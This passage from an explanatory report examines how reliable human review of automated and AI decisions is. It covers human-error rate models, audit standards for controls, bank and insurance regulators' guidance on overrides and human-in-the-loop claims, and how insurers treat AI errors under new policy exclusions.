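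Another method, HEART (the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), starts with a basic error probability for one of nine types of task. The analyst then multiplies it by (E − 1)·P + 1 for each of up to 38 conditions that make errors more likely. E is the condition's maximum multiplier, and P is the proportion of the full effect, from 0 to 1, that the analyst judges to apply.

*Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) gives maximum multipliers for human error rates of about 17 for an unfamiliar task, 11 for time pressure, 4 for distraction and 1.4 for boredom. Suppose a clerk normally gets 0.3% of entries wrong. If time pressure applies at half strength, the rate rises sixfold to 1.8%. If the clerk is also fully distracted, it rises to 7.2%.

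The evidence behind these multipliers is uneven. Bell and Williams assessed about 25,000 papers and other sources, but only 180 papers met their criteria. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, in some cases only because no new evidence contradicted them. They raised the multiplier for each unnecessary extra team member from 1.03 to 1.2 based on one new study, in which people failed driving tests more often when another person was present. HEART is therefore more useful for comparing two ways of organising a task than for predicting an exact error rate.

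Bridges and colleagues have their own formula for an operator's response to an alarm. It starts from an error rate of 0.0008, the lowest they consider possible, and multiplies this by a practice factor and by further factors for conditions such as stress, fatigue and the quality of procedures. For an operator who practises the response n times a year, the practice factor is:

(250/n)^0.6 + 0.4·(n/1000)²

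For an operator who practises once a year, the factor is about 27, which gives a failure probability of 2.2% in otherwise normal conditions. Practising once a month lowers that probability to about 0.5%.

But Bridges and colleagues say that written procedures in the process industry are normally no more than 75% accurate, which multiplies the error rate by 20, and that workers are normally slightly tired, which doubles it. Together, these factors raise the failure probability for annual practice to 88%, far too high for any credit. That is hard to reconcile with 98 successes in 98 drills. The three companies may have had unusually good procedures, the drills may have been too easy, or the multipliers may be too large.

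### Manual and automated controls in an audit

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, auditors test a company's controls, which are the checks that keep errors and fraud out of its financial statements. They consider whether a control depends on a person or is automated, and they generally expect an automated one to carry less risk, but only if the company also restricts who can change and run the software.

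Auditors test the two differently because people are less consistent than software. A manager who reviewed invoices carefully in March may have been rushing in June. Auditors therefore have to check whether the person has the authority and competence to do the job, and whether the control worked over a sufficient period. The PCAOB ranks the available tests from weakest to strongest:

- asking staff about the control
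- watching them carry it out
- inspecting the documents
- carrying out the control again independently

Asking staff is never enough by itself. A signature on a loan file is documentary evidence that an officer approved the loan, but an auditor who repeats the officer's check can find out whether the approval was justified. The auditor needs a reasonable sample, because if an officer skips the check on one file in ten, an auditor who examines 25 files still has a 7% chance of finding nothing wrong.

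The PCAOB says fully automated controls are "generally not subject to breakdowns due to human failure". An auditor who has tested one can therefore rely on that result in later years after verifying that the program has not changed, a practice called benchmarking. The PCAOB's standard sets no fixed interval for retesting, but the consulting firm Protiviti (2022) says companies generally consider three years appropriate.

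Unchanged software can stop working as a control if its inputs change. The PCAOB's example is a program that assumes every amount in a file is positive and fails when negative amounts appear. An AI model that its vendor updates every few weeks is poorly suited to benchmarking because last year's test covered a different model.

The PCAOB warns auditors not to infer from an absence of errors in the accounts that a control works. The same caution applies to a loan reviewer who has never let a bad loan through, because the model may not have proposed any. Auditors also use "override" differently from bank risk managers. To an auditor, "management override" is a hazard because it means that a manager improperly gets around a control.

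### Overrides in US bank guidance

US bank regulators have treated overrides mainly as evidence about the model. In joint guidance with the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC 2011), which supervises national banks, said that an override indicates that the model has limitations or is not performing as intended in some respect. The regulators told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track their results. They said that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved results, often meant that the model needed revision.

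The results of overrides are a better sign of whether a model needs rebuilding than the override rate. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study did poorly when they overrode the algorithm. If a bank's staff did as poorly when overriding a good model, and the bank looked only at the override rate, it could waste money rebuilding the model.

In April 2026 the agencies replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions only "overlays" and "adjustments" to a model or its output, and does not contain the word "override". It drops the instruction to track and analyse individual overrides, but still advises banks to compare a model's outputs with real outcomes.

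The new guidance is also narrower, applying mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, as well as fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so it might not cover a bank's equivalent of Michigan's MiDAS. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring and announced that regulators would ask for information about how banks use AI.

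Other countries' rules are stricter about overrides. The Central Bank of Bahrain's rule *CA-5.8.39* matches the BIS rules on approving and tracking overrides of credit ratings. The Central Bank of the UAE requires banks to document, justify and approve overrides, investigate whether weaknesses in the model caused them, and report them to the board. It also prohibits bank staff from ignoring an approved model because its results are commercially inconvenient.

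### The human-AI arrangement as a risk

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists 12 risks in its voluntary risk profile for generative AI, including "human-AI configuration", meaning the way people and an AI system are arranged or interact. According to the extract in *Expanded Vocabulary Research* (2026), the possible harms include "algorithmic aversion, automation bias", overreliance and emotional attachment to the system.

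NIST's category includes algorithmic aversion, which is unwarranted distrust of a machine, so it covers false overrides as well as missed errors. The Basel loss categories have no row for these. A bank that adopted NIST's category could list "officers approve without reading" as a separate risk, with an owner and a measurement, but it would still have to measure the failure rate itself.

### Do the engineering tests work for office decisions?

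In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), engineers usually give a person a probability of failure on demand of 0.1, meaning that the person fails one time in ten when needed. That figure does not apply to reviewers of AI. The probability was 0.61 for the programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, 0.40 for people who had to approve each action in Yan's experiment, and 0.86 for Anthropic's testers.

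Using 0.1 instead can produce a badly wrong forecast. Suppose clerks mistype the income on 29 of 10,000 loan applications a year, and software that checks the figure against the payslip misses one error in ten. About three wrong incomes then reach a loan officer each year. If the officer misses 10% of them, the lender decides an application using a wrong income about once every three and a half years. If the officer misses 61%, this happens nearly twice a year.

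One reason for the difference is that a plant operator responds to an alarm, which means something is probably wrong. A loan officer who reads every file usually has no such signal and has to find the error first. An escalated case is closer to an alarm, but only if the officer can see why the system escalated it.

LOPA also leaves out the harm a reviewer does by changing correct decisions. A loan officer who refused every application would stop every bad loan and so would have a probability of failure on demand of zero. At a chemical plant, an unnecessary shutdown is often much less harmful than an explosion, so engineers can reasonably concentrate on missed responses, but a lender also has to measure how often reviewers override correct decisions.

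The tests for independence, time and instructions are more useful because an organisation can apply them before it has failure data. A clerk who checks their own typing fails the independence test. The 1.2-second reviews that ProPublica reported at Cigna would fail the time test if the doctors' job was to judge medical need. Similarly, under PCAOB standards, auditors need less evidence to conclude that a control is ineffective than to conclude that it is effective.

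Offices need drills to show that a review works, but few run them. An office could collect the data faster than a chemical plant can. If an officer caught 29 planted errors out of 29, a lender could reasonably use a failure probability of 0.1 for mistakes of that kind. This test would be harder than the plants' drills in one respect, because nobody would hand the officer a card saying that something was wrong.

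## How do insurers treat human review of automated decisions?

Insurers do not seem to publish any credit for human review of automated decisions, although engineers credit a trained operator with stopping nine accidents in ten. The standard exclusions for generative AI that US insurers could adopt from January 2026 make no exception for outputs that a person has checked. Insurers also use AI to price policies and handle claims, and US state regulators have begun to ask them whether a human is in the loop.

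### Which policy pays for a wrong automated decision?

Liability insurance covers claims that others make against the policyholder, so it would not normally reimburse a lender whose model approved a bad loan. If an automated decision harms another person, which policy applies depends mostly on what that person alleges. Two law-firm articles, Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* and Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026), describe which policies might pay.

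| Policy | Example of an AI claim it might cover |
|---|---|
| Commercial general liability | An advertisement written by AI infringes another company's rights |
| Technology errors and omissions, a form of professional liability | A vendor's software is defective and causes a customer a loss |
| Cyber | An employee uploads confidential customer data to an AI tool |
| Employment practices liability | A hiring tool discriminates against applicants |
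| Directors and officers | Investors say the company exaggerated what its AI could do |

One faulty system can lead to several of these claims. If a hiring tool discriminates, the applicants may sue the employer, the employer may sue the vendor, and shareholders may sue the directors for praising the tool. Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, so a company can hold all five and still have no cover for part of the loss.

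Until recently, most policies did not mention AI. An insurer may still have to pay for an AI error that its policy does not exclude, which lawyers call "silent AI" cover.

### What the new exclusions remove

Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy wording for US insurers. Its January 2026 forms include three optional exclusions for generative AI, which PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) reproduces in full. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. CG 35 08 applies to separate policies for products and completed work.

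ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 40 48, defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". A chatbot clearly fits this definition, but a credit model that produces only a score is harder to classify, because an insurer could argue that a score is a response. This matters little for most lenders, since a wrongly refused loan causes a financial loss and general liability policies mainly cover other kinds of harm.

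The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. It applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. It could therefore exclude a claim about an ordinary scoring model as well as one about generative AI.

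Nobody yet knows how many policies will contain these exclusions. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, by the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", reports that Verisk expected insurers to adopt its forms quickly. By July 2026, insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted there, expects rapid adoption but thinks some insurers will charge extra for AI risk instead, because customers may avoid policies with broad exclusions.

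### Does it help if a person checked the output?

None of the three ISO exclusions has an exception for human review. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, an insurance broker's alert, warns that CG 40 47 may apply even if AI is only one contributing factor. Suppose a builder uses AI to draft safety instructions, which say a platform can hold 800 kg when the safe limit is 500 kg. An engineer approves the draft, and the platform collapses and injures a worker from another firm. On Gallagher's reading, the engineer's approval would make little difference to whether the exclusion applies, because the wrong figure came from the AI.

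The builder would have a better argument if the engineer had rejected the draft, calculated the limit by hand, and reached the same 800 kg. According to ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands*, courts generally read exclusions narrowly, and a policy may still pay if the injury could have happened without AI. The insurer may also have to defend the builder if only some of the allegations involve AI. A record of who wrote the figure could therefore affect the claim, even though the policy does not mention reviewers.

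The builder could also point to an assault exclusion that ISO introduced in the same set of forms, which expressly includes negligent supervision and monitoring. The AI exclusions do not, so the builder could argue that ISO would have listed negligent supervision of AI if it had meant to exclude it. The insurer could reply that the worker's injury still arose out of the AI's mistake.

That argument is harder to make under Berkley's wording. According to Insurance Journal, Berkley also excludes claims that a company failed to identify AI content from a third party, and claims about the company's own AI policies and procedures. The exclusion could therefore apply to a claim that the company reviewed its AI badly. Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* quotes another insurer's exclusion for claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI. Under that wording,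 the insurer could refuse to pay even if the engineer had discarded the draft.

| Exclusion | A person approved the AI's wrong output | A person rejected the output, then made their own mistake |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Probably no cover | Some chance of cover |
| Berkley | Probably no cover, even for a claim of poor review | Unclear |
| "In any way involving" generative AI | Probably no cover | Probably no cover |

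Courts could read the wordings differently. In July 2026, McMullin said there was still no leading case on how courts would interpret the exclusions.

### What insurers ask about reviewers

Insurers do not seem to publish premium discounts or policy conditions tied to human review, or exceptions to AI exclusions for reviewed outputs. Individual underwriters may still consider human review when setting a price or negotiating special wording. Fenwick reports that some insurers have raised premiums for AI risks or examined those risks more closely, and that changes in cover can appear in the questions on application forms.

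There also seems to be no standard public list of underwriting questions about reviewers. A useful guide comes from Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates the financial strength of insurers. In August 2026 Imsirovic told state regulators what an insurer should be able to show about its own AI, according to minutes published by NAIC (2026), the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. An underwriter could put similar questions to any company that wants cover:

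- Does the reviewer have enough information, time and authority to question the result?
- Which actions need approval, and does the level of approval rise with the stakes?
- Does the company log the system's actions well enough to reconstruct them later?
- Can a person stop the system and return it to a safe state?
- Can the company give an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process?

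Imsirovic said that insurers' most consistent answer to questions about AI governance is that a human is in the loop. Most of these answers came in conversation, and Imsirovic had seen little documentation to support them. Insurers evidently think others expect human review, but AM Best has not made it a formal test. The presentation did not change AM Best's rating criteria, and the agency has no official process for collecting data on AI governance.

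One example of a reviewer overriding the system is weak evidence that review works, since even the bail judges who did worse than their algorithm could have given one. An underwriter would learn more from a test that plants errors in the system's decisions to see how many the reviewers catch.

A company also takes a risk if it overstates its human review on an insurance application. Suppose it writes that a person checks every output, but its staff open only one file in ten. After a large claim, the insurer could refuse to pay, arguing that it priced the policy on false information.

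Review can still save a company money even if its premium doesn't fall, because the company keeps the savings on uninsured losses and on losses below its deductible. The lender in the earlier example would keep the €110,000 its reviewer saved, minus the cost of review, even if its insurer ignored the reviewer.

### Why insurers cannot price review from past losses

To justify a discount for human review using claims data, an insurer would need to compare companies that review their AI's decisions with companies that do not. Large claims are rare, so the comparison needs many companies. If 2% of companies without review made a claim each year, and review cut this to 1.5%, the insurer would need about 10,800 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year.

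Companies that review automated decisions carefully may also, for example, test their software better or use AI for safer tasks. An insurer would have to separate those effects from the effect of review. By the time it had enough claims to do this, many of the companies would be using different models.

Older claims records may be little help, because policies with silent AI cover gave insurers no particular reason to record whether AI was involved, let alone whether a person had checked its output. Fenwick reports that insurers find AI losses hard to model, partly because the systems are opaque.

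Lawsuits are easier to count, but the counts don't show whether human review raises or lowers risk either. Insurance Journal cites a Gallagher study in which AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% from 2021 to 2025. Patent and copyright cases made up 23% of the total. Many of these concern how developers built a system, so human review of its decisions could not have prevented them. The growth could also reflect wider use of AI rather than more errors per decision.

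Insurers also worry about many customers making claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a €100,000 claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about €1 million a year and rarely more than €2 million. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and a fault affects them all once a century, the average is still €1 million a year, but the insurer pays €100 million in the year the fault occurs. Reviewers could limit that loss if some of them recognised the fault early and warned the vendor.

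### Policies that cover AI errors

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The National Law Review names Munich Re and Armilla, a start-up that works with the Lloyd's insurance market. Fenwick says these products are at an early stage and few companies have bought them. It also warns that adding a list of covered AI risks to a policy can reduce a company's protection if the addition limits cover to the events listed.

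A policy that insures a model's performance has to define which errors count. Suppose it pays when the error rate exceeds 6%, and the model gets 5% of decisions wrong. The reviewer from the earlier examples, who corrects 60% of the model's errors but wrongly changes 5% of its correct decisions, raises the final error rate to 6.75%. The insurer would have to pay because of the reviewer's mistakes if the policy measured final decisions, but would pay nothing if it measured the model's original outputs.

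A policy based on the model's original outputs could also pay when the final decisions stayed within the limit. If the model's error rate rises to 10%, a better reviewer who corrects 60% of errors and wrongly changes only 1% of correct decisions brings the final rate down to 4.9%. A buyer should ask how the policy treats outputs that a person has changed. To support a claim, the buyer would need to keep the model's original answer, the person's change and evidence of the right answer.

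A large company can also insure itself through a captive, an insurance company that it owns. Fenwick suggests captives for losses that other insurers exclude or find hard to model, such as algorithmic errors. This arrangement comes closest to rewarding good review directly, because the company keeps the money if its reviewers prevent claims and bears the loss if they fail.

### Automate, augment or support

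US state regulators want to know what part people play when insurers themselves use AI. The NAIC has developed a questionnaire for this, first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and renamed in 2026. The September 2026 draft, the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, divides systems into three types.

| Type | What the system does | Can it count as having direct consumer impact? |
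|---|---|---|
| Automate | Works without human intervention | Yes |
| Augment | Suggests an answer to a person who decides, or advises them | Yes |
| Support | Gives a person information without suggesting a decision | No |

A system that automates or augments decisions counts as having direct consumer impact if its output could determine a final result for a customer, such as a premium or the refusal of a claim. The system therefore stays in this category even if an employee approves its recommendations. By contrast, Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply if an employee played a meaningful part in the decision.

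The distinction between "augment" and "support" may be too sharp. Software that summarises a claim without recommending a decision counts as support, but if it leaves out a doctor's letter, the adjuster may wrongly refuse the claim. Imsirovic lists claim summaries among the uses that need meaningful review because their output matters. Regulators can still ask about such a tool if the insurer classes it as high-risk, but the insurer sets the criteria for that classification.

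In the supplement, insurers are also asked to rate each model's inherent risk, meaning the risk before any controls. Human review is a control, so it should not lower that rating and can lower only the residual risk that remains afterwards. This prevents an insurer from calling a dangerous model low-risk just because someone signs off its decisions.

The supplement's questions about systems with direct consumer impact cover whether a human is in the loop, whether the system handles a high volume of transactions, how the insurer finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. A pre-pilot draft in NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) did not include these details. The questions about volume and staffing are useful because a small team may be unable to read everything it approves.

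But the supplement has no questions about how many errors reviewers catch or how many correct decisions they change. Cigna could have answered that a human was in the loop even if its doctors signed refusals without reading them. The supplement allows regulators to add their own questions, and a regulator would have to do so to find out how little the doctors read.

### The pilot in twelve states

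Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began testing the questionnaire in March 2026 and planned to continue through September. According to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026), they used it in financial examinations, examinations of how insurers treat customers, and more general inquiries. Each state could change the questions, which makes the answers harder to compare.

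The updates through August covered the pilot's progress and regulators' plans to revise the questionnaire, but not insurers' answers about their reviewers, so they provide no evidence on whether reviewed systems make fewer costly mistakes. The regulators clarified what counts as material and as direct consumer impact. They also changed how the questionnaire handles generalized linear models, a common type of statistical pricing formula, which several commenters had wanted to leave out. The NAIC planned to consider a final version for adoption at its November meeting.

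The supplement is optional for regulators, and according to its governance section, the questions create no new requirements for an insurer's AI programme. It may affect human review mainly by requiring insurers to write down what their reviewers do, instead of mentioning them in conversation.

### Matching review to the stakes

AM Best's approach ties the amount of oversight to what a system can do and how much harm it could cause. Imsirovic said that the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), an EU supervisory body, takes a similar risk-based and proportionate approach. Under this approach, an assistant that finds research for an underwriter would need less review than software that extracts facts from medical records, and an agent that pays claims would need the most.

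The last case is becoming more urgent. Imsirovic cited a study by the UK AI Security Institute, working with the Bank of England, of more than 177,000 tools for AI agents. Tools that change something in an outside system grew from about a quarter of usage to 65% over 16 months. The number of servers that let agents make payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. An insurer could let an agent look up policies but require a person to approve each payment above a set amount, and automatically block payments that would exceed a daily total.
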